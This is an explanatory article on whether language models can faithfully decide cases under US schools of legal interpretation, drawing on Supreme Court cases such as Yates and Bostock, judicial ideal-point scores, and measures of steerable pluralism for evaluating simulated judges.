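# Whether language models can faithfully simulate schools of legal interpretation

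## The schools of interpretation and the question put to models

Legal interpretation is deciding what a legal text means and how it applies to a dispute. Judges who read the same words can reach different results, partly because they hold different views of how law should be read, called interpretive stances. A user can ask a large language model to decide a case as a judge with a particular stance would. The model may decide as such a judge would, or it may give its usual answer in that judge's vocabulary. Nearly all the evidence on which of these happens concerns United States federal law, so the relevant schools are American.

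### Statutes

Textualism and purposivism are the two dominant schools of statutory interpretation. According to *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for Congress, both hold that Congress makes the law and that a judge is its faithful agent. Both also accept that it is usually impossible to discover what the legislators who passed a statute intended for a situation they never considered. Each school therefore constructs an intent without relying on what those legislators actually had in mind. Textualists hold that a statute means what its enacted words would convey to a reasonable reader, whatever its drafters hoped to achieve. Purposivists hold that a judge should read a statute in a way that carries out Congress's goal in passing it.

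Textualists point out that the words are what Congress enacted. An awkward phrase may be the result of a compromise, and a judge who smooths it over may undo the deal. They also argue that judges who look for unexpressed intentions are free to find their own. They consider purpose only as far as the text shows it, and many of them usually decline to use legislative history, the record of committee reports and debates behind a law.

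Purposivists reply that legislatures pass statutes for a purpose. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, the mid-century scholars who gave the school its classic form, asked judges to presume that legislators are "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise. Purposivists read committee reports because members of Congress use them to explain their purposes. They also think that evidence of purpose can constrain judges more than the text alone does, making them less likely to read their own intentions into a statute.

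Brannon illustrates the difference with a 2006 Supreme Court case, *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*. Parents who had won a suit under a special-education statute wanted the school district to pay for the expert who had helped them. The statute allowed "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, found no hint of expert fees in those words and stopped there. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, relied on the legislative history and on the statute's aim of guaranteeing disabled children a good public education. Breyer granted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely".

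### The Constitution, and judging in general

Originalists hold that the meaning of a constitutional provision was fixed when it was adopted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Modes of Constitutional Interpretation* (2018), they usually argue that the text had a public meaning that a judge can identify objectively, and that the judge's task is to reconstruct it. Part of originalism's appeal is that it is meant to restrain federal judges, who are unelected and can strike down what elected bodies have done.

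Living constitutionalists hold that the application or meaning of constitutional provisions properly develops over time. Justice William Brennan, a leading defender of this view, wrote that those who would confine rights to the values articulated in 1789 "turn a blind eye to social progress" and refuse to adapt overarching principles to new circumstances. In his view, the principles remain fixed while their application changes. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known originalist of recent decades, described living constitutionalists as judges who decide what a changing society needs and then "find" law to match. Few living constitutionalists would accept that description, so a model instructed to follow it will simulate the school as an opponent sees it.

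Formalism and realism are views about judging as a whole. Formalists hold that judges decide, or should decide, by legal materials alone. Realists hold that policy, morality and sympathy also move them. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, treat the two views as ends of a spectrum, with formalists stressing how far law determines the answer and realists stressing how often it leaves room for moral or political judgment. Formalism can be a claim about how judges should decide, whereas the early realists of the twentieth century used sociology and psychology to study how law operated in practice. A formalist could accept much of what they found and conclude that many judges were doing the job badly. An instruction to "decide as a realist" therefore turns a description into a recommendation, and someone has to specify what it recommends.

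Pragmatists hold that judges should weigh the practical consequences of rival readings before choosing between them, but people use the term in different ways. Richard Posner, a former federal judge, defined pragmatic judges as people who try to do the best they can for the present and future, without feeling a duty to stay consistent with past officials. Breyer, in an interview with the ABA Journal after retiring from the Court, used "pragmatism" to mean examining a law's purpose and considering the consequences of a decision, which puts him much closer to the purposivists.

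Consequences can enter into textualist interpretation too. Textualists have long criticised reasoning from consequences, and Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, contrasts this criticism with what textualist judges do in practice. Slocum and Tobia (2025), in *Pragmatic Textualism*, tested with 2,185 people whether and how consequences affect the way people understand the words of a rule. If ordinary readers take consequences into account, a textualist who defers to them has a reason to do the same.

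### Is a fish a tangible object?

In August 2007 a Florida officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico and measured 72 red grouper as shorter than the legal minimum of twenty inches. The officer wrote a citation and told Yates to keep the fish in separate crates. Yates had the crew throw them overboard and put larger ones in their place. Almost three years later federal prosecutors charged him under section 1519, a statute that punishes anyone who destroys "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Yates was sentenced to thirty days, out of a maximum of twenty years. Congress had passed the section in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that employees of Enron and its auditor had been shredding documents.

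The textualist argument for the conviction is that a tangible object is a thing one can touch, and a fish is such a thing. Justice Elena Kagan (2015) made this argument in her dissent in *Yates v. United States* and supported it with context. The statute's word "any" is broad. Dozens of other federal laws and rules use "tangible object" or "tangible thing", and courts have applied those phrases to guns, heroin and cattle. A neighbouring statute on witness tampering has nearly the same three nouns, and everyone agrees that "object" has its ordinary meaning there.

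A purposivist can argue for Yates just as naturally. Congress was responding to the shredding of financial records, it headed the section "Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records", and nobody voting on it in 2002 had fish in mind. On this view, a "tangible object" is one that stores information, such as a hard drive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reached that result for a plurality of four, but mostly with textual tools. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *Yates v. United States* (2015), she conceded that the phrase on its face covers fish. She then relied on the heading, the section's place in the criminal code, and two old canons, or rules of thumb, for reading lists. One canon gives listed words related meanings; the other limits a general term at the end of a list to things like those before it. She resolved any remaining doubt in Yates's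 favour under the rule of lenity, which applies to ambiguous criminal statutes. The comment also suggests that the opinion reflects a concern about fair warning, since Yates had received only a civil citation and had little reason to expect a felony charge.

Ginsburg took the trait shared by the listed things to be storing information. Kagan answered that if they must share a trait, it is serving as evidence, which is what an obstruction statute is about, and a fish can do that as well as a logbook can. She also described the statute's purpose more broadly. The drafters had called Enron "only a case study", and they meant to close a gap in existing law, which punished people who induced others to destroy evidence but not people who destroyed it themselves. That gap covered physical objects of every kind. So each side had an argument from text and an argument from purpose, and much depended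 on how broadly one described the list or the goal.

The votes crossed party lines. Breyer, Justice Sonia Sotomayor and Chief Justice John Roberts joined Ginsburg, and Alito supplied the fifth vote in a separate opinion based on the statute's nouns, verbs and title. Scalia and Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas joined Kagan in dissent. Three Democratic appointees and two Republican ones voted for Yates, while one Democratic appointee and three Republican ones voted against him. The votes also did not divide simply by school of interpretation, since Alito and Breyer, the textualist and the purposivist of the *Arlington* case, both voted for Yates.

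In her dissent, Kagan thought section 1519 "a bad law", too broad and too harsh, but she would still have upheld the conviction because rewriting statutes is a job for Congress. A stance sometimes leads a judge to a result the judge dislikes, and an imitation that never does this leaves out much of the stance's purpose.

Later that year Kagan remarked at Harvard Law School that "we're all textualists now". She took it back in a 2022 dissent, where she wrote that the Court was textualist only when it suited the Court. Judge Rachel Kovner returned to the question in a 2025 lecture, which Harvard Law School covered in *Are we all purposivists now*. The schools are real, but their labels are less precise than they appear in a one-line instruction to a model.

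### What an instruction can change

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the numbers to make the true continuation more likely. A network trained on enough judicial opinions, briefs and law review articles becomes good at continuing a page in the style of Scalia or Breyer. Developers then apply instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question rather than continuing with more questions, as it might have before. They usually then train it on people's ratings of its answers. These later stages give the model a consistent style and, on many contested questions, a consistent tendency to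 answer one way.

Users and companies steer the finished model with text. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or person deploying the model places before the conversation. A persona is a character described in those instructions, such as a federal appeals judge with a given record. A stance prompt specifies which interpretive stance the model should apply. All three change the text the model continues, and so the probabilities of what comes next, without changing the numbers inside the network.

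The same model can still give different answers to the same question. The software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so one early pick can lead an opinion to a different result. Coan and Surden warn that a model's output can vary from day to day or even minute to minute. When they put two famous constitutional cases to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2024, the answers also depended heavily on how they framed the question. A single reply is therefore weak evidence, and a model's default view, meaning the answer it gives to a legal question when no stance is specified, is best estimated from many runs.

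Suppose a model with no stance prompt usually rules for Yates, and a researcher then tells it to decide as Kagan would. If it upholds the conviction, the prompt has changed the decision. If it rules for Yates again but now cites dictionaries and canons, the prompt has changed only the wording of the reasons. It may also return much the same opinion as before. The last two outcomes are both collapse, which means that the model gives its default answer under a stance whose holders would answer differently. If the researcher had instead told it to decide as Alito would, a ruling for Yates would have been correct and would not count as collapse, but the ruling alone would not show whether the prompt had any effect.

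A model may change its decision when assigned a school of interpretation and still misrepresent that school. It might turn every textualist into a literalist who ignores context, or every realist into someone who favors the more sympathetic party. Such caricatures fall short of what researchers call steerable pluralism, which requires a model to answer faithfully from the perspective it has been given.

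A model that imitates a judge's language but votes according to its own default view causes more trouble for some users than for others. A lawyer preparing to argue before a particular judge may use a model to rehearse. If the model has this flaw, the lawyer gets practice with the judge's vocabulary but a false idea of which arguments will win. The problem is more serious for researchers who simulate courts. Nine personas that share one default view can agree far too often, which distorts any estimate of how a different bench would have ruled. The problem is least serious for a judge who wants to test a first reading of a statute. A well-made argument from the other school is useful to that judge even when the model's vote is worthless, provided the judge does not treat the vote as a second opinion.

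## How judges of each school actually decide

To check a simulated textualist, a researcher needs a record of what real textualists do. Most of that record is votes, which political scientists have used to place judges on a scale from liberal to conservative. Legal scholars have also counted how often each kind of argument appears in opinions, and two asked judges directly how they read statutes.

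### Placing a judge on a line

An ideal point is a judge's position on a scale, estimated from patterns of votes. In the underlying model, each case offers a choice between two outcomes on a line, with liberal outcomes towards the negative end and conservative ones towards the positive end. The model assumes that a judge has a favourite spot on the line and likes an outcome less the further it is from that spot.

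Call the judge's position θ, the conservative outcome c and the liberal outcome l. If dislike grows with the square of the distance, the judge's preference for the conservative outcome over the liberal one is

(θ − l)² − (θ − c)² = (l² − c²) + 2(c − l)θ

The θ² terms cancel, which leaves a part that depends only on the case, l² − c², and a part that multiplies the judge's position, 2(c − l). The first is the case term, α, and the multiplier is the discrimination term, β. Judges are not perfectly predictable, so the model adds a random disturbance that follows the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The result is

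Probability of a conservative vote = Φ(α + βθ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023), in *Measuring Political Preferences*, describe this formula as the central building block of models of judicial ideal points.

If the liberal outcome sits at −0.25 and the conservative one at 0.25, then α is 0 and β is 1. A judge at 1.5 votes for the conservative side with probability Φ(1.5), about 93%, and a judge at −1 with probability Φ(−1), about 16%. If both outcomes move to the right, to 0.75 and 1.25, even the "liberal" result is fairly conservative, and α becomes −1. The same two judges, whose positions have not changed, now vote for the conservative side 69% and 2% of the time.

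In some cases the judge's position hardly matters. With a case term of 2 and a discrimination term of 0.1, the two judges vote for the conservative side 98% and 97% of the time. A low discrimination term can also mean that the justices split in a way that doesn't follow the liberal-to-conservative line. In *Yates*, the fish case, Kagan voted with Scalia and Thomas, while Ginsburg voted with Roberts and Alito. No single cut through the line produces that split.

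A researcher has only the votes, and must estimate the judges' positions and both case terms together. No one has to decide beforehand which side of a case is conservative because, as Epstein and colleagues explain, coding each vote as "with the majority" or "not with the majority" gives identical positions. The method places judges on a line according to who votes with whom, and the researcher must then interpret what the line means.

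Researchers usually interpret the line estimated from American justices' votes as ideology, because the ordering matches what informed observers say about the justices. But studies reviewed by Epstein and colleagues found that judges on the Norwegian Supreme Court divided over how far to defer to the government, and that the main division on the European Court of Human Rights was between activism and restraint. Those disagreements are about the judge's role, so they are much closer to differences in interpretive stance than to differences in party. The line estimated from American votes could therefore reflect method as well as politics, and the votes alone would not show how much of each.

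### Current positions, and how they move

The best-known estimates of Supreme Court justices' positions are the Martin-Quinn scores, which cover every justice who has served since October 1937. A simple ideal-point model gives each judge one position for a whole career, but Martin and Quinn let the position change smoothly over time. Their model uses a justice's position in one term as the best first guess for the next, then adjusts it based on the new term's votes. A few odd votes move the estimate slightly, while a lasting change in voting moves it a long way.

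The 2023 and 2024 scores below come from Epstein, Martin and Nelson (2025), *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term*, and the 2010 scores come from Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 2010*. A term is named after the year it begins, so the 2024 term ended in the summer of 2025.

| Justice | 2010 term | 2023 term | 2024 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia Sotomayor | −1.67 | −4.17 | −4.19 |
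| Ketanji Brown Jackson | not on the Court | −2.60 | −2.80 |
| Elena Kagan | −1.43 | −2.07 | −1.85 |
| John Roberts | 1.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Amy Coney Barrett | not on the Court | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Brett Kavanaugh | not on the Court | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Neil Gorsuch | not on the Court | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Samuel Alito | 2.00 | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| Clarence Thomas | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.11 |

Roberts moved most among the conservatives. In the first hypothetical case above, with α at 0 and β at 1, he would have voted for the conservative side 92% of the time in 2010 but only 63% of the time in 2024. Someone who simulates "Chief Justice Roberts" therefore has to choose a year. But the change in his score doesn't prove that his views changed, because the scale depends on the cases and colleagues of each term. A justice can appear to move when the Court starts taking different cases.

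Small gaps in the table mean very little. Barrett, Kavanaugh and Roberts are so close that the report gives them probabilities of 35%, 34% and 27% of being the median of the nine justices. Researchers have also placed language models on similar scales by having them vote in past cases, and small gaps there deserve the same caution.

### A conservative vote can look like a textualist one

Judges' votes record the outcomes they chose, but not the method they used to reach them. This would matter less if each school had a mix of liberals and conservatives, but on today's Supreme Court, the justices most closely identified with textualism are Republican appointees who mostly vote conservative.

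According to the data report by Epstein and colleagues, Alito cast 16% of his votes for the liberal side in the divided cases of the 2024 term that had a clear ideological direction, Thomas 19% and Gorsuch 39%. A program that always picked the conservative side would therefore have matched Alito in 84% of those cases, Thomas in 81% and Gorsuch in 61%. On that evidence it would seem a decent simulation of Alito or Thomas, even though it never read a statute or applied textualism.

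Gorsuch is the most useful of the three for telling method and ideology apart, because the line does not describe Gorsuch's votes very well. Gorsuch's score lies between Kavanaugh's and Alito's, so if only position on the line mattered, Kavanaugh would agree with Gorsuch at least as often as with Alito. In the 2024 term, Kavanaugh agreed with Alito in 74% of divided cases and with Gorsuch in 45%. The term before, the figures were 73% and 53%. Each term had only about thirty divided cases, so chance could explain some of the gap, though the gap was in the same direction both terms. Gorsuch and Thomas, both committed to text and original meaning, agreed in only 55% of the divided cases of 2024, while Alito and Thomas agreed in 97%.

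Several scholars have looked for a second dimension that would account for votes of this kind. Fischman (2019), in *Politics and Authority in the U.S. Supreme Court*, finds a persistent divide besides the one between liberals and conservatives. It has appeared most often in cases about the right to a jury trial, the right to confront witnesses, police searches, punitive damages and the interpretation of criminal statutes. *Yates*, with its strange line-up, belongs to the last of these categories. Fischman reads the divide as a disagreement about how to determine the limits of the authority of juries and other legal actors. Another account puts the second divide between legalism, which favours sticking to legal rules, and pragmatism. If either account is right, part of what makes a judge a textualist or a pragmatist shows up in votes, mostly in criminal cases and hardly at all in the disputes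 that make the news.

Bailey (2023), in *Dimensionality on the Supreme Court*, is less optimistic. When a statistical model estimates a second dimension without a predefined concept, the result is hard to explain and changes over time. Bailey prefers to start with a concept, such as respect for precedent, and test whether it pulls justices away from their usual left-right positions. This helps explain some important outcomes, but less so in recent years. A clean "textualism score" would therefore probably be hard to extract from the current Court's votes.

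Lauderdale and Clark, in *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes*, also use the text of the opinions. They apply a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. For example, the majority opinion in a 2012 case about strip searches in jails used "jail" 50 times, "search" 45 times and "detainee" 37 times, so the model can group it with other opinions about searches and prisoners. Each justice gets a position on every topic, and the justice's position in a given case is the average of these, weighted by how much of the opinion is about each topic.

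Suppose a hypothetical justice's position is 1.5 on business cases and −0.5 on police searches. If an opinion is 80% about searches and 20% about business, the justice's position for that case is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5, or −0.1. With α at 0 and β at 1, that gives a 46% chance of a conservative vote. If the proportions are reversed, the position becomes 1.1 and the chance 86%, whereas a single career-long score would give the same chance in both cases.

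Lauderdale and Clark got the best fit with 20 to 30 topics. In their earlier article, *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* (2012), they found that the justice in the middle changes with the issue. Anthony Kennedy, who was considered the swing vote, was in the minority in nearly a third of the eighteen 5–4 decisions of the 2009 term.

An interpretive stance, though, is supposed to apply to all topics, from patents to police searches. A justice who is liberal about searches and conservative about business might be following one consistent method or might have mixed political views. The topic model describes the outcomes in more detail but doesn't explain why the justice reached them.

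### The tools judges use

Researchers can count the reasons judges give in their opinions. Krishnakumar has done much of this for the Supreme Court under Roberts, chief justice since 2005. The results do not fit the textbook picture of either school very well.

*Backdoor purposivism*, an analysis of 499 statutory cases decided between 2006 and 2017, finds that the purposivist justices still argue from purpose in the traditional way, but pay more attention to text and use more textual canons than their predecessors did in the 1970s. The article also finds that the textualist justices have been practising a form of purposivism without openly acknowledging it.

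Substantive canons are rules of interpretation based on a policy or value rather than on how language works, such as the rule of lenity that Ginsburg used in *Yates*. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* covers 296 cases from the Roberts Court's first six and a half terms, and finds that Scalia invoked such canons in 11.0% of the opinions he wrote and Thomas in 11.7%. These rates are surprising because critics often accuse textualists of relying on the canons to reach the results they want. A simulated textualist who invoked lenity or constitutional avoidance (preferring a reading that raises no constitutional doubt) in every other opinion would match the critics' description rather than the two justices' record.

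As the previous section noted, textualists also argue from consequences. Krishnakumar complains that theorists have treated all such arguments as one kind. The earlier *Statutory Interpretation in the Roberts Court's First Era* (Krishnakumar 2010) had already separated two groups of justices who weigh different consequences. One group asks mainly whether a reading will be workable: how hard it is to implement, how much it burdens the courts, and whether the resulting rule is clear and predictable. The other asks whether the resulting policy is consistent over time, arbitrary or just. An evaluation of a simulated judge should therefore record whether the judge worries that a rule will be hard to administer or that it will be unjust, because these are quite different concerns.

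All of these counts share the weakness that the arguments in an opinion may not be the ones that persuaded its author. An opinion is a public justification, often written to keep the votes of four other justices. A justice might also cite legislative history only because the other side did.

Abbe Gluck, a law professor, and Richard Posner, the pragmatist former judge, interviewed 42 sitting federal appellate judges about how they read statutes. *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the findings at length. No judge accepted the label "textualist" without qualification, and even those who cared most about text chose descriptions like "textualist-pragmatist". Every judge used legislative history. Most disliked dictionaries, and very few said they read the whole statute or even began with its text. No judge was a thoroughgoing purposivist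 either. Only one said they started from purpose, and none thought purpose more important than the text.

These judges differed mostly by age, by whether they sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and by whether they had worked in Congress. Younger judges relied more on rules and canons, while older ones spoke more openly about filling gaps in statutes as a kind of lawmaking. The party of the president who appointed them made no significant difference, though the sample was small.

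The post cites a comment by the law professor Chris Walker that the 42 judges interviewed may not be representative, and that some may have adjusted their answers to suit Posner, who is well known for his strong views on the subject and for being unkind to people who disagree. A judge talking to Posner might well play down any enthusiasm for dictionaries. Even so, it seems unlikely that the courts below the Supreme Court are full of pure textualists who all hid their views, so a model that plays "a textualist federal appeals judge" as a younger Scalia is probably simulating a rare kind of judge.

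### Ideology or law?

According to the attitudinal view, a long-standing position in political science, justices vote for the results they prefer and find the legal reasons afterwards. Little stops them, because they have life tenure and no higher court can reverse them. If this is right, a faithful simulation of the Supreme Court depends mainly on modeling the justices' political preferences correctly, because their interpretive stances have little effect on how they vote.

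The voting record supports this view well. In the divided cases of the 2024 term, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 81% of the time and Republican appointees 32% of the time, a gap of 49 percentage points. The average gap since 1953 is 22 points. In the 1986 term, when Scalia joined the Court and textualism began its rise, the gap was 12 points.

That trend is awkward for textualists, who have long defended their method on the ground that it leaves judges less room for politics than legislative history does. Brudney and Baum (2026), in *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?*, call this the constraint hypothesis and present the first systematic study of it, drawing on more than 660 labour and employment decisions from 1969 to 2024. Krishnakumar (2025), reviewing their work in *Is Textualism Akin to Letting Judges Look Over a Crowd and Pick*, welcomed it as a first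 foray and said much more work was needed. The widening gap does not settle whether textualism constrains judges, because presidents may also have become better at choosing nominees who vote as expected.

More direct evidence comes from cases in which justices on opposite sides use the same tool to reach opposite results. If textualist tools constrained judges, this should happen less often with them than with the tools textualists distrust. According to the abstract of a study of such cases, reproduced in beSpacific's *Dueling Canons*, justices disagree extensively over the meaning of the text itself, but at low and virtually identical rates over legislative history, purpose, dictionaries and the canons of language. By this measure, dictionaries and language canons constrain justices about as much as legislative history and purpose do, and plain meaning, the most important textualist tool,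 constrains them less. A textualist could answer that justices have more chances to disagree about the text because it is in dispute in nearly every hard case.

Using ideal points to support the attitudinal view is also circular, because the scores are calculated from votes and then used to explain votes. Epstein and colleagues point out that if a judge counts as conservative because of conservative votes, one has only shown that the judge's votes predict the judge's votes. A measure that is independent of votes avoids this problem. The usual one scores justices from newspaper editorials about them published before their appointment, but it works better for civil rights than for subjects like tax, and it cannot track changes in a justice's views.

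The best evidence that law does constrain judges comes from the cases where they agree. The Court decided 42% of its 2024 cases unanimously. KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026) reports that by late June 2026, more than half of that term's first 46 decisions were unanimous, although a dozen harder cases were still undecided. It also reports that just under 14% of decisions from 2020 to 2024 split along ideological lines. Gorsuch has cited the frequency of unanimous rulings with some pride, because lower courts had disagreed on these disputes.

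A defender of the attitudinal view can answer that liberals and conservatives sometimes want the same thing, and that a justice may go along with a result because dissenting takes effort and annoys colleagues. Standard ideal-point models leave out this second possibility because they assume that judges vote sincerely for the outcome they like best. Epstein and colleagues describe a model by Fischman that includes the burden of dissenting and predicted votes on appellate courts more accurately than the standard models.

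The interviews offer a better test because they cover a rule that many judges openly disliked. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Most of the judges outside Washington opposed it, yet every judge said they were bound by it, and all but one applied it in their opinions. Gluck and Posner found little sign of the judges' distaste in how they wrote. However, the three who disliked it most deferred less than half the time, which was less often than the others. So the law constrained most of these judges to follow a rule they would not have chosen, but it constrained the strongest opponents less. The same may not be true of Supreme Court justices, who, unlike these appellate judges, have no higher court above them.

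### When textualists disagree: *Bostock*

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people "because of" their sex. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare worker, shortly after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) and two cases decided with it, the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute covers people fired for being gay or transgender.

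Gorsuch's majority opinion was textualist throughout. He reasoned that an employer acts "because of" sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. Suppose two employees are both attracted to men and differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, it does so partly because he is a man. Few people in 1964 expected this result, but Gorsuch held that such expectations cannot override the meaning of the law's words.

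Alito, joined by Thomas, also argued from the text but reached the opposite result. He wrote that ordinary readers in 1964 would have taken discrimination because of sex to mean treating men and women unequally, and that sexual orientation is different from sex. He argued that an employer could refuse to hire gay applicants without knowing any applicant's sex. He compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship that "sails under a textualist flag". Kavanaugh dissented separately, accusing the majority of reading the words literally instead of in their ordinary sense. He wrote that a ban on vehicles in a park literally covers a baby stroller, but no good judge would apply it to one.

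All three opinions claimed to follow Scalia's tradition, but the justices disagreed about how to apply it. *Textualism's Defining Moment* calls "new textualism" Scalia's greatest legacy. Gorsuch applied the meaning of each part of the phrase separately. Kavanaugh wanted to read the phrase as a whole, and Alito gave great weight to how people at the time would have understood it. The general definition of textualism does not determine which approach is correct.

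The votes are also hard to sort by interpretive school. Roberts and all four Democratic appointees, including the purposivist Breyer, joined Gorsuch's opinion. None of them wrote separately, so the record doesn't show whether Breyer was persuaded by the textual argument or would have reached the same result from the statute's purpose.

A model told only to decide *Bostock* as a textualist could therefore vote either way and be faithful to the school, but if it is told to decide as Gorsuch or as Alito, only one vote is correct. A researcher who wants one correct vote without naming a judge has to write a more detailed stance prompt that says whether to read a phrase piece by piece or as a whole, and how much weight to give what readers at the time would have expected.

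## What faithful steering requires and how to measure it

A stance prompt can change a model's answers without making them faithful to the stance, so researchers need a definition of faithfulness they can test. Later studies of steering build on the definition of steerable pluralism in *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). That definition uses a set of attributes, which can be values, groups of people or schools of thought. A response faithfully reflects an attribute if it is "consistent with, or follows from" that attribute. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to the set if it can be given any query and any attribute in the set and respond in a way that faithfully reflects the attribute. In legal use, the query is a case, the attribute is a stance such as purposivism, and the response is a decision with reasons.

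Being consistent with a school of interpretation is a much weaker condition than following from it. In *Bostock*, for example, a vote for either side was consistent with textualism, but neither vote followed from textualism's general definition.

Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring steerability with a faithfulness score for each attribute. The scores could come from human annotators or from a reward model (a second network that grades responses) trained for each attribute. They add that the right measure depends on the attribute. An ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a population may disagree about it. Schools of interpretation fall between the two, since they settle some cases and leave their members divided over others.

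### Other kinds of pluralism

A model can represent disagreement in other ways. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. Asked about *Yates*, the fish case, it would set out the arguments for and against the conviction. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of federal appellate judges would rule for Yates, the model would rule for him in about 60% of its runs.

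A model can do both of these well and still be impossible to steer. It might survey the arguments in *Yates* fairly but reach the same verdict under every stance prompt. Matching a population's overall split can hide even worse errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups still predicts the correct overall share, 50%. A simulated bench could likewise match a court's overall record even though its textualists vote the way the court's purposivists did.

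Steerable pluralism has limits too, some of which Sorensen and colleagues state. The choice of which attributes to offer users can be subjective or arbitrary. A company that offered textualism and originalism but left out living constitutionalism would be taking a side. A broadly defined attribute can also reduce the people it is meant to represent to a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need to test combinations of attributes. That seems sensible for judges, since the appellate judges whom Gluck and Posner interviewed differed by age and by whether they had worked in Congress.

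### Describing, predicting and deciding

Three tasks are easy to confuse. A model can describe a stance, for example by explaining textualism or recognising it in an opinion. It can predict how someone who holds the stance will vote. Or it can decide a case under the stance, working from the legal materials to a result.

A good forecast of a ruling is weak evidence that a model can decide as a textualist would, because a forecaster can use shortcuts that a judge can't. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *The Statistics* (2025), the Supreme Court affirmed the lower court in only 15 of the 59 cases it reviewed with full opinions in the 2024 term. A forecaster who knows this will usually predict reversal. A judge can't decide a case on that basis, and neither can a model that is supposed to be applying a judge's method.

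A model may also be able to identify the answer a perspective requires without giving that answer when told to adopt the perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas about cultural values. Two otherwise identical prompts gave a model a question, two possible answers and a description of a perspective. One asked which answer expressed the perspective, and the other told the model to answer according to it. If a model picks the right answer for the first prompt but not the second, it can identify what the perspective requires but does not apply it. If it fails both, it may not understand the perspective. The same pair of prompts would work for a statute, with two possible holdings in place of the two answers.

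### Professed method or actual conduct

An evaluator also has to choose whether to test a model against the method a school professes or against its members' conduct. These may differ greatly. In their study of labour and employment decisions, Brudney and Baum found that textualism had virtually no constraining effect on the justices' ideological leanings. The result was especially robust for majority opinions by conservative justices since the late 1980s. They did find evidence of constraint in an earlier period, when conservative justices were writing majority opinions that relied on legislative history.

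If that is right, a model that applied textualism without any political leaning would be faithful to the professed method but would often mispredict textualist justices' votes. A model that had learned to vote conservative would predict those votes better but would not be faithful to the method. Votes are the right standard for judging how well a model imitates the justices' conduct. Whether it follows their professed method is better judged by experts who know how the method works, ideally including some who believe in it.

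Prompts often mix the targets. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study that simulates the justices' questions at oral argument, gives its model short profiles of them. The profile of Thomas begins by calling him "a textualist who makes up part of the Court's conservative bloc". That is reasonable for a lawyer rehearsing an argument, who wants to simulate the judge as a whole. But in a test of whether a model can apply textualism, the words "conservative bloc" would let the model guess many of the answers without doing any interpretation.

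### A hundred cases

At a minimum, a model should give different answers when the stances lead to different results. Suppose that textualists and purposivists reach the same result in 70 of 100 cases and opposite results in the other 30. A collapsed model gives the textualist answer every time, whatever its prompt. It still scores 100% as a textualist and 70% as a purposivist, for an average of 85%. On the 30 diverging cases alone, it scores 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing.

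An overlap of 70% is realistic. According to *The Statistics*, even Thomas and Kagan joined the same opinion in 60.3% of the 2024 term's cases. They must have agreed on the result at least that often, because justices can also support the same outcome in separate opinions.

The test also needs cases where the schools agree, because a model can exaggerate the differences between them. A model might answer every case correctly as a textualist and give the opposite answer every time as a purposivist. It would get every diverging case right under both prompts but invent a disagreement in the 70 cases where there is none. The table compares these two models with one that steers fairly well. Each figure is the average of the textualist and purposivist scores.

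| Model | 70 agreed cases | 30 diverging cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the textualist answer | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| Makes the schools disagree every time | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| Right in all agreed cases and in 24 of 30 diverging cases under each prompt | 100% | 80% | 94% |

The model that steers fairly well scores only nine points higher than the one that doesn't steer on all 100 cases, but 30 points higher on the 30 diverging cases. That sample is small, though, so a model that gets 24 of the 30 right has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

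Survey research gives another reason to report the two groups separately. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models given personas generally predict people's answers better on questions where people differ widely than on questions where they mostly agree. Without personas, the pattern reverses. This did not hold for every model and survey, but a single average would hide the pattern.

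The collapsed model can do well on some published measures. Sorensen and colleagues describe a benchmark score that sums a model's performance on each objective when steered towards it. In the hundred-case example, the collapsed model would earn 170 of 200 possible points. Their formal condition for steerability is that a model steered to an objective does at least as well on it as when steered to any other. A model that never changes its answers satisfies this condition, because all the comparisons are ties.

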